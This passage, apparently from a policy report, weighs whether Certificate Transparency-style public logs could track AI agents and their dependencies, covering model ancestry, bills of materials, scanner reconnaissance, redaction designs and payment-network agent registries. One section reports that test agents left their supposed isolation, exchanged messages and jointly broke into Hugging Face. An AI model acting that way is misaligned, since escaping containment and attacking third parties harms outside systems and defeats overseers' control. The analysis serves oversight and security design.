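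The assumption also fails if all 100 agents use the same intermediary, because the intermediary's link to the tool is then either logged or missing for all of them. If it is logged, the log shows about 42 of the 100 agents. If it is missing, the log shows none, even if all 100 have declared their own links to the intermediary. The average over many such cases is still 18, but no single case would be close to that. One registration by a widely used intermediary can therefore reveal more than dozens of registrations by its customers.

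Weighting agents by the number of orders they handle could change the results further. Suppose each of the 100 indirect users handles ten times as many orders as any other agent. The tool's failure would then affect 68% of all orders, although only 40% of the agents depend on it. The log, which includes 18 indirect users on average, would account for about 23% of the affected orders.

Longer chains are much harder to follow. At 42% per link, a reader could follow about 7% of three-link chains and one in 2,500 nine-link chains. For a reader to follow half of the nine-link chains, the log would need to show about 93% of single links.

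### Concentration among certificate authorities

Since every web certificate names its issuer, researchers can measure how many sites rely on each CA. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 232,490 popular domains in the European Union and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). The domains came from Google's February 2025 list of the million sites that Chrome users visit most. US-based CAs had issued 75.9% of the certificates in the EU group and 77.8% in the BRICS group. Let's Encrypt alone had issued about 41% and 42%, respectively.

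Their program connected to each site and saved the certificates that the server sent, instead of taking them from the CT logs. Researchers can use this method to find out which certificates are in service, which they can't learn from a log. According to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), it is safe to assume that any certificate a browser encounters is in at least one log, but not every logged certificate is on a server. The logs also don't record whether a certificate is used for a website or a mail system. Counting log entries would exaggerate Let's Encrypt's share, because its certificates last 90 days and a site using them needs at least four times as many a year as a site with annual ones.

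Researchers can use the same approach to examine CT's own infrastructure. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (2020) studied logs run by only five operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo.

Let's Encrypt's 41% measures reliance, which may be much larger than exposure. If Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates, existing ones would keep working until they expired, and many sites could switch to another free CA in the meantime. A mass revocation would leave them less time. Azevedo and colleagues note that CAs revoked many Russian domains' certificates after Western sanctions over the war in Ukraine. The Russian government set up its own CA, but Chrome and Firefox do not recognize it, so the affected sites had no easy way to get replacement certificates that worked in those browsers.

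### The AI Agent Index

For agents, researchers have had to collect the edges by hand. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They chose these from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that were open to the public and needed no programming. For each agent, they looked for 45 pieces of information in public sources, such as documentation and company websites. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

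Nearly all the agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Apart from those three companies, only Chinese developers run their own models. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price rise, an outage or a fall in safety at one of the three could affect many agents at once.

The Index gives good evidence of concentration but not enough to calculate exposure. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among model providers, so the provider an agent actually uses depends on each customer's settings, which are not public. Support for MCP shows that 20 agents can call outside tools, but not which tools their users have connected. Staufer and colleagues used search volume and company value to help select agents, and neither measures how much work an agent does. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or about 17%.

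The furniture maker's purchasing agent would not be in the Index, because it does only one kind of job. There may be many such agents for every general-purpose one, and they may well rely on the same three model families. An index compiled by hand cannot cover them all, which is the best argument for having operators declare the edges themselves.

### Family trees of models

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing models. People who upload a model there can name the *base model* they made it from, and researchers have used these declarations to draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws on the records of 1.86 million models. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has eighteen direct descendants, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. The whole tree contains 147 models over five generations. If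 someone found a dangerous flaw in IBM's model, the tree would list 146 others to check.

The trees contain only the relations that people have declared. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025 and kept the 148,729 that at least one user had liked. After adding those models' declared ancestors, they had 152,246 models and could link 39,942 of them, about 26%, to a named training dataset. When a record names no base model, readers can't tell from it whether the model was trained from scratch, and so has no parent, or its author left the field blank.

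Declared edges often lack detail too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that model authors left more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty. A reader may therefore know a model's parent without knowing whether its author fine-tuned the parent or only quantized it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) lists inconsistent names among the obstacles to tracing a model's ancestry.

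Outsiders can recover some of the missing edges. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program searched each model's description page for the names of other models, after the structured field for the base model had been removed. The names it found included the correct parent in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. All of these models had a known parent, so they may be better documented than most. For models with poor descriptions, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) proposes comparing the weights, which works only if they are public.

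Jewitt and colleagues also traced models forward to the software that uses them. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for each model's full name, then analysed the Python files to confirm that the code loaded the model and did not just mention it. After removing projects with no GitHub stars, they had 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, covering 28,516 applications. None of the application developers had to register anything. However, the method only works on public code, and most companies keep their agents' code private.

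### Dependencies nine steps back

Hong and colleagues traced ancestry in much more detail for 15 families of models. They read the technical reports and recorded 13 kinds of dependency, including training data, fine-tuning and the use of one model to filter or generate data for another. They found 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 models, datasets and other items, some of which were nine steps from the finished model. A second researcher classified a sample of 285 dependencies and almost always agreed with the first.

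The largest map is of OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Its developers avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their restrictive licence. But they trained OLMo 3 partly on prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, which took some of its prompts from another dataset, Big-Math, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. Ai2 had checked the first link in this chain, but the problem was at the third. Whether this breaches the licence is a legal question, but Ai2 could not have considered it without seeing the whole chain.

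OLMo 3's map is the largest partly because Ai2 discloses more about its training data than the makers of closed models, whose maps are much smaller. Every map except that of Alpaca, a small model from 2023, includes sources that the reports do not name. A smaller map therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model depends on fewer things.

A distant ancestor may also have little effect. A dataset nine steps back may have contributed only a few sentences to the final training data, and the map does not record how many. An investigator can use the map to decide where to look, but then has to test the model to find out whether a flaw reached it.

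### Downloads as weights

Downloads are the best public measure of how much people use open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads.

Even these figures can overstate use, because some software automatically downloads an old model every time its developers run their tests, although nobody uses the answers. To reduce this effect, Longpre and colleagues often counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. The figures can also understate use, since a company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers.

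They found real shared intermediaries like the one in the invented example. Three groups that convert other developers' models into more convenient formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year. If these groups did not declare which models they had converted, a log could fail to link more than a fifth of downloads to the original models. An attacker who altered the converted files could also reach many users without touching the original developers' copies.

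### Bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) lists each part's name, version, supplier and dependencies among the minimum contents under a widely used US standard. An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) adds models, datasets and their documentation. If every agent's log entry included such a list, a program could join the lists into a dependency graph.

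Existing SBOMs suggest that the graph would have many gaps. Most people generate them with automatic tools, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that tools for JavaScript and Rust projects disagree substantially about which dependencies to include. If a project has no *lockfile*, a file that records the exact version of every package, a tool may return an empty list. The standards do not precisely define which dependencies belong in an SBOM, so each toolmaker decides.

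*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that 74.4% of the dependent packages detected had no explicit version. If versions 1.0.16 and later of a package are malicious and an SBOM gives only the package's name, a security team cannot tell from it whether their own copy is safe. *Mind the Gap* adds that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require publishers to produce SBOMs, and that publishers will have no way to detect the faults their tools introduce. The law may therefore produce many more SBOMs without making them much more complete.

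AIBOMs are even less complete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Their tool scores each AIBOM out of 100 by the share of expected fields that are filled. The average was 54.31 and the highest was 68.70. Fields that a program can fill in by itself, such as the model's name and version, were always present. Only 39% of the AIBOMs named a dataset. All of them described the model, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful. Because the score measures only whether fields are filled, an AIBOM with false entries could score as high as an accurate one.

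Agents pose an extra problem because a tool that builds an SBOM from a project's packages will not normally detect a model or service that the agent calls over the internet. The furniture maker's operator would have to add the model version, the catalogue and the payment service by hand and update the list whenever one changed. Some companies will also regard their list of suppliers as a trade secret.

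### Warnings from a partial map

Supporters of a log can reply that a partial map is still useful after a compromise. In the invented example, an investigator could warn the operators of 144 agents at once, and the other 256 would be no worse off than if there were no log. The DigiNotar case offers some support, since certificate data helped Mozilla find the affected site operators, but it is a single case with nothing to compare it with.

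The reply is stronger than 36% suggests, because a warning can travel along links missing from the log. Suppose the 100 indirect users share one intermediary, and its link to the tool is in the log. The investigator warns the intermediary, which knows its own customers and can warn all 100, including those that never registered. Counting the 126 direct users in the log, 226 of the 400 exposed agents receive the warning. If the intermediary's link is missing, only the 126 do.

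However, the tool's operator may already have a better list. If every caller needs an account, the operator can email all its direct customers within the hour, and a public log adds little. The log is most useful when the operator cannot or will not send the warning. DigiNotar kept quiet about its intrusion, and the publisher of postmark-mcp carried out the attack himself. A publisher may also not know who downloaded its package without an account.

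Readers may mistake the partial map for a complete one. A regulator who saw 144 of 1,000 agents connected to the tool might report an exposure of 14% when the true figure was 40%, and decide the tool did not need supervision. Software can make the same mistake. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of the SBOMs that GitHub generates, found that missing or inexact versions force security tools either to flag too many vulnerabilities or to ignore affected components entirely.

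A partial map can leave a company worse off than no map. Say the furniture maker wants a backup catalogue that does not rely on the same model as the first. The log shows no link between the second catalogue company and that model, so the furniture maker signs a contract with the company and cancels its arrangement to order by telephone. If the second company uses the model but has never declared it, an outage of the model will stop both catalogues. Without the log, the furniture maker might have asked the company directly or kept the option to order by telephone.

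Part of the remedy is to record what is unknown. The AI Agent Index uses "None" where Staufer and colleagues confirmed that a feature was absent, and "None found" where they only found no public information about it. Hong and colleagues include unnamed sources as separate items on their maps. A log could likewise require every entry to include a label marking its list of dependencies as complete, partial or missing, though readers would still have to trust the operator's answer.

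The operator could also publish an estimate of the log's coverage. Auditors could choose a few hundred agents at random from another source, such as the customer records of several payment companies, and inspect what each one calls. If 42% of the links they found were in the log, a reader who saw 126 direct users could estimate the true number as 126 ÷ 0.42 = 300. The estimate would be wrong if users of this tool declared their links more or less often than others. It would also give only a total, so the operators of the other 174 agents would still receive no warning.

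## What publication gives away, and logs that are only partly public

Attackers can read a public log as easily as investigators can, and some already use CT logs. When a company gets an ordinary certificate for `payroll-test.furniture.example`, the name enters the logs, where anyone can find it. Without CT, an outsider would have to guess the name or find it some other way.

Host names often reveal what a server does. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, counted the labels in front of the domain in logged certificates. The most common by far was "www", but 8.2 million names had the label "cpanel", which suggests a control panel that might attract password guessers. The researchers also combined common labels with known domains to guess new names. Of the 210.7 million combinations they tested, 18.8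 million worked, so a log can help people find hosts it does not list.

Certificates that name an organization also link its domains to one another. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Using Certificate Transparency as an Attack / Defense Tool* explains how to search for an organization's name, then for each domain found. It suggests that some of the hosts will be easy targets because interns set them up without following the IT department's procedures.

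### How quickly scanners arrive

Researchers have measured the effect with *honeypots*, servers that nobody has a legitimate reason to visit. Scheitle and colleagues created 11 random 12-character host names, revealed them only through CT logs, and recorded who looked up the names and who connected. One machine tried 30 ports, the numbered channels through which a computer offers its services. None of the operators identified their scanning machines as part of a research project.

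| Experiment | First DNS lookup | First connection |
|---|---|---|
| Scheitle and colleagues, 2018 | 73 to 197 seconds | About one to two hours for nine names, more than nine days for two |
| Pletinckx and colleagues, 2021 | 23 seconds | 84 seconds |
| Kondracki and colleagues, 2021–22 | Not reported | 5.9 minutes on average, 12 seconds at the fastest |
| *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, published 2025 | Not reported | 7 seconds at the fastest |

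Scanners seem to have become faster since 2018, although an experiment with thousands of certificates is more likely to record a very short time than an experiment with 11.

The 2018 experiment had no comparison group. Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues added one in *Certifiably Vulnerable* (2023) by giving some servers logged certificates and others self-signed certificates, which did not enter the logs. The result depended on the type of internet address. Scanners can search the whole of IPv4, the older address system, and they found both kinds of server. DNS queries for the logged name came from 2,291 addresses, and queries for the unlogged name came from 1,641. IPv6 has far too many addresses to search, and there the logged server received about 2,700 packets while the unlogged one received none. DNS queries surged each time a certificate was renewed, but Pletinckx and colleagues considered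 the extra traffic "fairly mild".

In *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis tried to find out what the visitors wanted. Over ten weeks they obtained 4,657 certificates for names that contained a famous brand, names that suggested software attackers often target, and names that contained a fruit, vegetable or colour. The sites received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 addresses. Most addresses visited only the names with brands, and nearly 80% of the visitors to those names made a single request. Security companies looking for fake PayPal or Apple sites would behave this way.

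A minority of the addresses were clearly hostile. The researchers grouped the addresses into 539 campaigns according to the files they requested, and 105 campaigns included at least one malicious request. These requests came from 272 addresses, under 1% of the total, while 675 addresses tried to log in to remote-access services. These figures may understate the danger, because the sites showed only a short notice about the study, so some attackers probably lost interest. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) found about 300 scanners that arrived only after its honeypots had certificates.

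Early visits matter because many sites are not ready for them. In *Ready or Not, Here I Come*, Kondracki, Ferdman and Nikiforakis checked 548,238 new sites several times during their first week in the logs. Of these, 200,421 (37%) tightened their security only after the certificate was public, including 124,307 that had at first left services such as databases or remote login open to the internet. Callan and Soroko (2022) report in *CT Log-Enabled Attacks on WordPress Sites* that attackers have used the logs to find new WordPress sites and install malware before the owners secured them. Owners can avoid this by securing a site before they request its certificate.

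### Why the logs still show full names

Companies asked early on for *redaction*, a way to keep private host names out of the logs. Entrust's *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016) dates the discussion at the IETF to 2014. Symantec even ran a special log, Deneb, that hid subdomains. Messeri, in *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis*, lists the methods that engineers considered for a name such as `top.secret.example.com`:

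- **Question marks.** The log would show `?.?.example.com`, so even the domain's owner could not tell from the entry which host the certificate covered.
- **Hashes.** The log would show a hash in place of each private label. Anyone could hash likely words such as "mail" and "payroll" and look for a match.
- **Salted hashes.** The CA would add a random value, called a salt, before hashing. If the salt were in the logged precertificate, readers could still test their guesses. If it were only in the final certificate, a monitor without that certificate could not check the name.

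Messeri reported that engineers could not agree on what was practical, and that both CAs and browser makers were unhappy. Stradling and Messeri wrote a formal proposal, *Domain Label Redaction* (2017), but the IETF lists the draft as expired. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) showed how to hide subdomains with a cryptographic commitment, a sealed value that its maker can reveal later but cannot change. It left open whether anyone could efficiently hide whole domain names.

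Redaction would have helped some domain owners at the expense of others. Sleevi (2016), in *Certificate Transparency and Name Redaction*, noted that some owners wanted their names kept secret while others wanted none of theirs hidden. A bank might want none hidden because, if an attacker obtained a false certificate for `login.bank.example` and the log showed only `?.bank.example`, the bank might mistake the entry for one of its own.

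Redaction could also have hidden phishing sites. Scheitle and colleagues found the name `paypal.com-account-security.money` in the logs. The registered domain is `com-account-security.money`, and the phisher could add any label in front of it. A rule that let owners hide such labels would have hidden "paypal", the part of the name that reveals the phishing.

Chromium's guide says that no proposal managed to balance these interests, and that Chrome does not support redaction and has no plans to. Site owners can instead get a *wildcard certificate* for `*.furniture.example`, which covers `payroll-test.furniture.example` without naming it. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* points out that researchers therefore cannot discover every host name from the logs. The drawback is that any server with the wildcard certificate's private key can pose as any host the certificate covers,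 so a thief only has to break into the least secure server that holds the key.

A company can use a private CA for internal machines, but it has to install that CA's root certificate on every device that connects to them. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* adds that companies can configure Chrome on their own computers to accept unlogged certificates for chosen domains. Entrust also suggested leaving a private certificate out of the logs. Since Google's rule of June 2026, CAs in Chrome's root store can no longer offer that option.

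### What an attacker could learn about agents

An agent registration would be harder to disguise than a host name, because every ANS name contains the full host name and version, so an operator cannot use a wildcard. A bank that registered `mortgage-adviser.bank.example` would reveal the product to anyone reading the log. In the April draft, the log entry comes before the operator publishes the agent's DNS records, so competitors could read about the agent before customers could find it.

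If entries also listed dependencies, a rival could see which catalogue and payment service the furniture maker uses. The payment company could see that its customer had no second provider, and might raise its prices.

Lists of components would help attackers find software with known flaws. With CT, they can only guess from domain names what software a site runs. Ravalico, Trevisan and Drago (2025), in *Reconnaissance via Certificate Transparency Logs*, searched one day's entries for keywords from 27 popular web applications and found over 96,000 candidate domains. When they visited the domains, the median match rate was 10.9%. An attacker with a log of agent components could search for the exact version of a flawed package. The agent's own version number would be less useful, because an outsider does not know what the furniture maker's version 1.4.0 contains.

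An attacker could also use the dependency map to choose which component to compromise, using the same exposure calculation a regulator would use to choose which one to supervise. The attacker can manage with a much less complete map than the regulator. In the earlier example, the log showed only 144 of the 400 agents that depended on a tool, but an attacker would need no more than that to see that the tool was worth attacking.

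A public log of agents' dependencies would give attackers information that they would often struggle to get otherwise, because an outsider who scans an agent's endpoint cannot normally see which payment service it calls. In this respect, dependencies are more like the IPv6 addresses than the unlogged IPv4 server, which scanners found anyway. The common reply that attackers can find such information without a log is partly true of web servers, but less so of agents' dependencies.

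### What defenders find in the same entries

CT's openness has helped defenders. Pletinckx and colleagues report that in 2016 Facebook's monitoring found unwanted certificates for some of its domains within an hour of issue, and that the certificates were revoked immediately. Scheitle and colleagues identified more than 126,000 possible phishing domains that imitated five well-known services, and reported phishing domains to the affected companies and emergency response teams.

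Researchers have also used the logs to answer questions that CT's designers did not have in mind. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) studied subdomains that criminals had taken over because the names still pointed to abandoned cloud services, and used old certificates to trace this activity back to mid-2017. *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024) collected 4.6 million different certificates from the logs in two weeks and compared each with the DNS records in which domain owners state which CAs may issue certificates for their domains. Scanning servers would have missed certificates that were not in use, such as backups.

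None of these researchers had to convince a log operator that their question was worth asking. If access to the logs were restricted, some of this research would not happen, and nobody would know which studies were missing.

A log could publish some fields and restrict others. Tool descriptions are the easiest to justify publishing, because a tool's server already sends them to its callers and any security researcher can check them. Publishing dependencies is the hardest to justify, since they reveal the most to attackers and rivals.

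### A log of hashes

Suppose an investigator discovers that criminals control the tool in the earlier example and wants to know which agents use it. A public log of dependencies would directly show the agents that had declared they use the tool, unless the log published only hashes.

Each entry might be the hash of a line such as "buyer.furniture.example uses pay.example". The furniture maker could show the line to an insurer, who could check that it was in the log by a certain date, but the investigator would see only meaningless strings.

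Without a salt, this secrecy would be weak. With 1,000 known agents and 100 known tools, there are only 100,000 possible lines, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in less than a second. Both the investigator and an attacker could then answer the question. A long random salt in each entry would stop them both. Engineers faced the same choice with redacted host names.

Hashes work better when the reader already has the document. In ANS, an operator may submit a detailed description of its agent, and the log records only the description's hash. As Courtney and colleagues intend, a customer who receives the description from the operator can use the hash to check that it has not changed. The customer cannot read the description in the log.

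Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a log that combines hashes with encryption. The tool's operator makes the entries, so the agent cannot falsify them:

1. The agent calls the tool with an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The tool's server writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The server encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a log with witnesses.
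4. The owner finds the receipt by using the token's hash, then decrypts it.

Each receipt records an actual call, so an owner could use its receipts to measure how heavily its agents rely on each tool. Outsiders could still learn something from the receipt's header, which in Figuera's design is unencrypted, identifies the tool's signing key and contains a hash of the access token. The investigator could probably count the tokens that agents had used with the compromised tool, but could not tell whose they were. Figuera acknowledges that tool operators currently have no reason to issue receipts.

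### Key transparency

Messaging services face a similar problem. To send an encrypted message, a phone needs the recipient's public key, which it gets from the service. A dishonest service could supply a false key and read the message. Publishing everyone's key in a log like CT's would expose the false key, but it would also reveal who uses the service.

*Key transparency* hides that list while letting users check their own keys. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues proposed an early design, CONIKS, in 2015. It works like this:

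1. The service uses a secret key to turn each user's name into a position in a Merkle tree. Outsiders cannot calculate the position themselves, but they can verify a proof that the service calculated it correctly.
2. The service stores a commitment to the user's public key at that position.
3. At regular intervals it signs and publishes the tree's top hash.
4. Each user's phone looks up its own name and checks that the tree contains the right key.
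5. When someone wants to send that user a message, their phone looks up the same name and checks the key against the same top hash.

WhatsApp introduced such a system in 2023, and Cloudflare audits it. An auditor can check, without seeing users' phone numbers, that each new tree properly extends the last. As in CT, the service could still create a split view unless people compare top hashes.

For agents, this design would protect the names of unreleased products. The furniture maker could look up its own domain and find a registration it had not ordered. But a supplier could no longer search for names that resemble its own, because nobody could list the entries. The investigator would have to know an agent's name before looking up its dependencies, and that name is most of what the investigator is trying to find.

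Lookups create another privacy problem. If a payment company checks each customer's agent in a log, the log's operator can see which agents the company deals with and may gradually build a dependency map of its own. Courtney and colleagues do not make the registry responsible for keeping such queries private, but recommend that directories use techniques such as private information retrieval.

### Logs among partners

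Courtney and colleagues also allow partner organizations to share a semi-private ANS registry and log, which they call an *extranet*. The furniture maker, its timber suppliers and the payment company could use one to record their dependencies in full without letting outsiders read them. To do so, they would have to add fields that ANS lacks.

If 40 of the 400 exposed agents belonged to the partners, a partner could find up to 40. An investigator outside the group would find none and would have to ask each such group separately. The partners might also be rivals, so a second furniture maker in the group could read about the first one's suppliers, which may be what the first most wanted to hide.

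Outsiders also could not tell whether the partners had rewritten the log. A witness could solve this without reading the entries. If the partners published witnessed tree heads, anyone could check that the log had kept its old entries. The tree heads would show outsiders only how many entries the log had and how fast it was growing.

### The EU database

A regulator can require companies to disclose information they would not publish voluntarily. The EU's AI Act sets up a database for the high-risk systems listed in one of its annexes, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must register these systems before putting them on the market. Most of the information is public, including the provider's name, the system's purpose and a short description of how it works.

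The database also records some dependencies. A public authority that uses one of these systems has to register that use and link to the provider's entry, so anyone could find the public bodies that had registered their use of a faulty recruitment system. Private companies generally do not have to register their use.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. The public therefore sees least about some of the systems that could do the most harm if they failed. But publishing those entries could help criminals and hostile states.

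The Act does not require signed tree heads or consistency proofs, so outsiders have to trust the Commission to preserve the record. The investigator would not find the answer in the database either, because the Act does not require a list of the tools a system calls, and the furniture maker's purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will probably be some time before anyone can judge how complete the database is.

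| Design | Who can read entries? | Who can check the record? | What is lost? | Which agents use this tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes | People who already have the original text and the salt | Anyone | Searching and research by outsiders | No answer |
| Key transparency | Anyone who knows a name, one entry at a time | Users check their own entries; auditors check the tree | The full list, and searches for look-alikes | An answer only for agents the investigator can name |
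| Partner log | The partners | The partners, and outsiders if there are witnessed tree heads | Public scrutiny of the entries | The partners' agents, for partners only |
| EU database | Everyone for the public part, authorities for the rest | Outsiders have no cryptographic check | Proof that the record is intact | No answer, because the database does not list tools |

A regulator could combine several of these designs. Operators would encrypt their lists of dependencies so that only the regulator could read them, and publish the encrypted entries in a log with witnesses. After an attack, the investigator would name the compromised tool, and the regulator would warn the operators that had declared it without telling the investigator who they were. Outsiders could check that nobody had removed an entry, but they would have to trust the regulator to warn all of those operators.

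## Which conditions of Certificate Transparency hold for agents

Written out as an argument, the case for CT has five premises:

1. Every certificate that browsers accept comes from a known CA that others can hold responsible.
2. Browsers refuse certificates that nobody has logged.
3. Someone can tell a false entry in the log from a genuine one.
4. The entry fixes the fact that users rely on, which is the link between a key and a domain.
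5. When a CA issues a false certificate, browser makers can penalize it.

If an attacker then keeps a false certificate out of the logs, browsers reject it, and if the attacker logs it, the domain's owner can find it and have it blocked. Each premise removes a way for the attacker to succeed. If browsers accepted unlogged certificates, for example, the attacker would simply not log the false one.

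### Agents that need nobody's signature

Browsers accept a website's certificate only if a CA has signed it, so certificates pass through a limited number of known organizations, but an agent can run without anyone's signature. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) considers agents on people's own computers, where no company keeps a central record and the user is the provider, operator and overseer. These agents have no issuer to submit log entries for them.

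Hosted models are closer to the web's arrangement because only the company running one can declare what it is serving. Downloadable models have far more sources because anyone can upload a modified copy. Anyone can also publish a tool, but Go's checksum database shows that a log of downloadable code can work without the author's cooperation.

Supporters of agent registration can answer that CT covers only servers whose owners want browsers to accept them, and that an agent log could likewise cover agents whose operators want suppliers, banks and websites to accept them. This answer works for the furniture maker's purchasing agent, which is useless unless suppliers take its orders, but not for agents that don't need anyone's acceptance.

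In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their computer-security skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had no customers, and no supplier or bank had to decide whether to accept them, so OpenAI would have had no reason to enter them in a registration log.

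A law could require AI companies to register agents under test, but the entries would probably have been of little use to Hugging Face. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face could have linked the intrusion to a log entry sooner only if the intruders had identified themselves, and intruders seldom do. A log entry also would not have replaced the controls needed to keep the agents inside the test.

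### Websites that check signed requests

CAs log certificates mainly because Chrome won't load a page without proof of logging. A log for agents needs someone in a similar position, who controls something the agent's operator wants and who can turn away an unlogged agent without losing much.

Websites are one possibility. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a standard way for agents to sign their requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. If the purchasing agent visited a timber supplier's website, the check would work like this:

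1. The furniture maker publishes the agent's public keys at a web address it controls.
2. The agent's software signs each request with a matching private key. The request includes the address of the keys and an expiry time for the signature, preferably no more than 24 hours away.
3. The supplier's server fetches the keys from that address and checks the signature. It saves the keys for later requests.
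4. The supplier applies its own policy, which may be to serve the agent, limit its requests or block it.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major write that it does not prove who operates the agent, that the agent is benign or that anyone authorized the request. An operator can abandon one address and start again at another. The draft includes no measure to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognize their agents.

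The protocol uses no public log, so, as with DNS-AID, outsiders can see what the operator publishes now but not what it published before. The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can only remove the key and wait for each website's saved copy to expire. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), covers lists of signing agents that give the addresses of their keys. Each website still fetches the keys itself.

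Websites could go further and refuse agents that are not in a log. Under the draft, a server can already answer an unsigned request with an error that asks for a signature, and it could ask for proof of logging in much the same way. Chrome can reject every unlogged certificate because every secure website has a certificate. But most web requests, including those from people, are unsigned, so a shop that rejected them all would turn away nearly all its human customers. Meunier and Major state that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated or evading anything, and that their draft gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. An agent that operates an ordinary browser could therefore leave out the signature and pass for a person.

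This objection is much weaker for endpoints that only software uses. People don't visit the catalogue company's MCP server, so the company could refuse every unsigned or unlogged caller without losing a human visitor, though it might lose some business from operators who had not registered their agents. Cloudflare and other network companies that filter traffic for many websites could offer the rule to all their customers. If enough customers switched it on, these companies would have some of the influence that Chrome has over CAs.

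### Payment networks

Payment networks already refuse unapproved agents. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants verify agents and avoid malicious bots (Visa, 2025). An approved agent signs its requests, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants to check the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants, or network companies acting for them, check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

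Visa also makes its own check before an agent can pay. Its developer documentation describes three systems for early tests, certification and live payments, and Visa must approve each move from one to the next. Before live use, the agent's provider must also register with the Visa Agent Registry Service, so that Visa can validate the agent's signature when the agent asks for payment credentials.

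Visa asks for more evidence of identity than ANS does. An intermediary that signs up another company's agent has to supply that company's legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It also has to supply either a business number, such as a tax number, or details of the company's payment-processing bank. The minimum ANS registration proves control of a domain. But Visa's sign-up has no required or optional field for the agent's model or tools, so the registry would not show those dependencies.

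Visa can thus refuse agents, which is a power that a public log depends on, but its documentation mentions no such log. Visa itself approves the agents, keeps the registry and checks the signatures. If a fraudster obtained approval for an agent in the furniture maker's name, the furniture maker would have no public list to search. It would depend on Visa to notice the fraud, much as domain owners depended on CAs to notice wrongly issued certificates before CT.

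Mastercard describes a similar scheme, in which agents that pass certification go into a trusted registry that merchants can query directly or through a network company. Its framework for retailers uses Web Bot Auth to admit approved agents while "blocking untrusted traffic". That is a stricter use of signatures than Meunier and Major's draft supports, and a retailer that adopted it would still have to avoid blocking people. A registry that merchants can query is also more limited than a list that anyone can read. A merchant can check whether a particular agent is approved, but the furniture maker would need to search for its own name to find a false entry.

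These schemes are in live use, though probably on a small scale. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had bought goods from independent European merchants and that it was working with more than 30 card issuers in Europe. It named four merchants but did not say how many purchases the agents had made. The head of lastminute.com, one of the four, called the work a pilot and said it was "early days". Merchants keep control over how agents use their sites, so Visa's approval of an agent does not oblige them to serve it.

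The schemes cover only part of what agents do. An agent with its owner's ordinary card number could fill in a checkout form as a person would, unless the shop detected it. The furniture maker may pay its timber suppliers by bank transfer, and many agents never pay for anything. Within those limits, a payment network is probably the best candidate for the browser's role. It could require proof of a public log entry at its existing registration step. The main reason for it not to do so is that the log would show competitors which companies it had signed up.

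### Agent software, model companies and cloud providers

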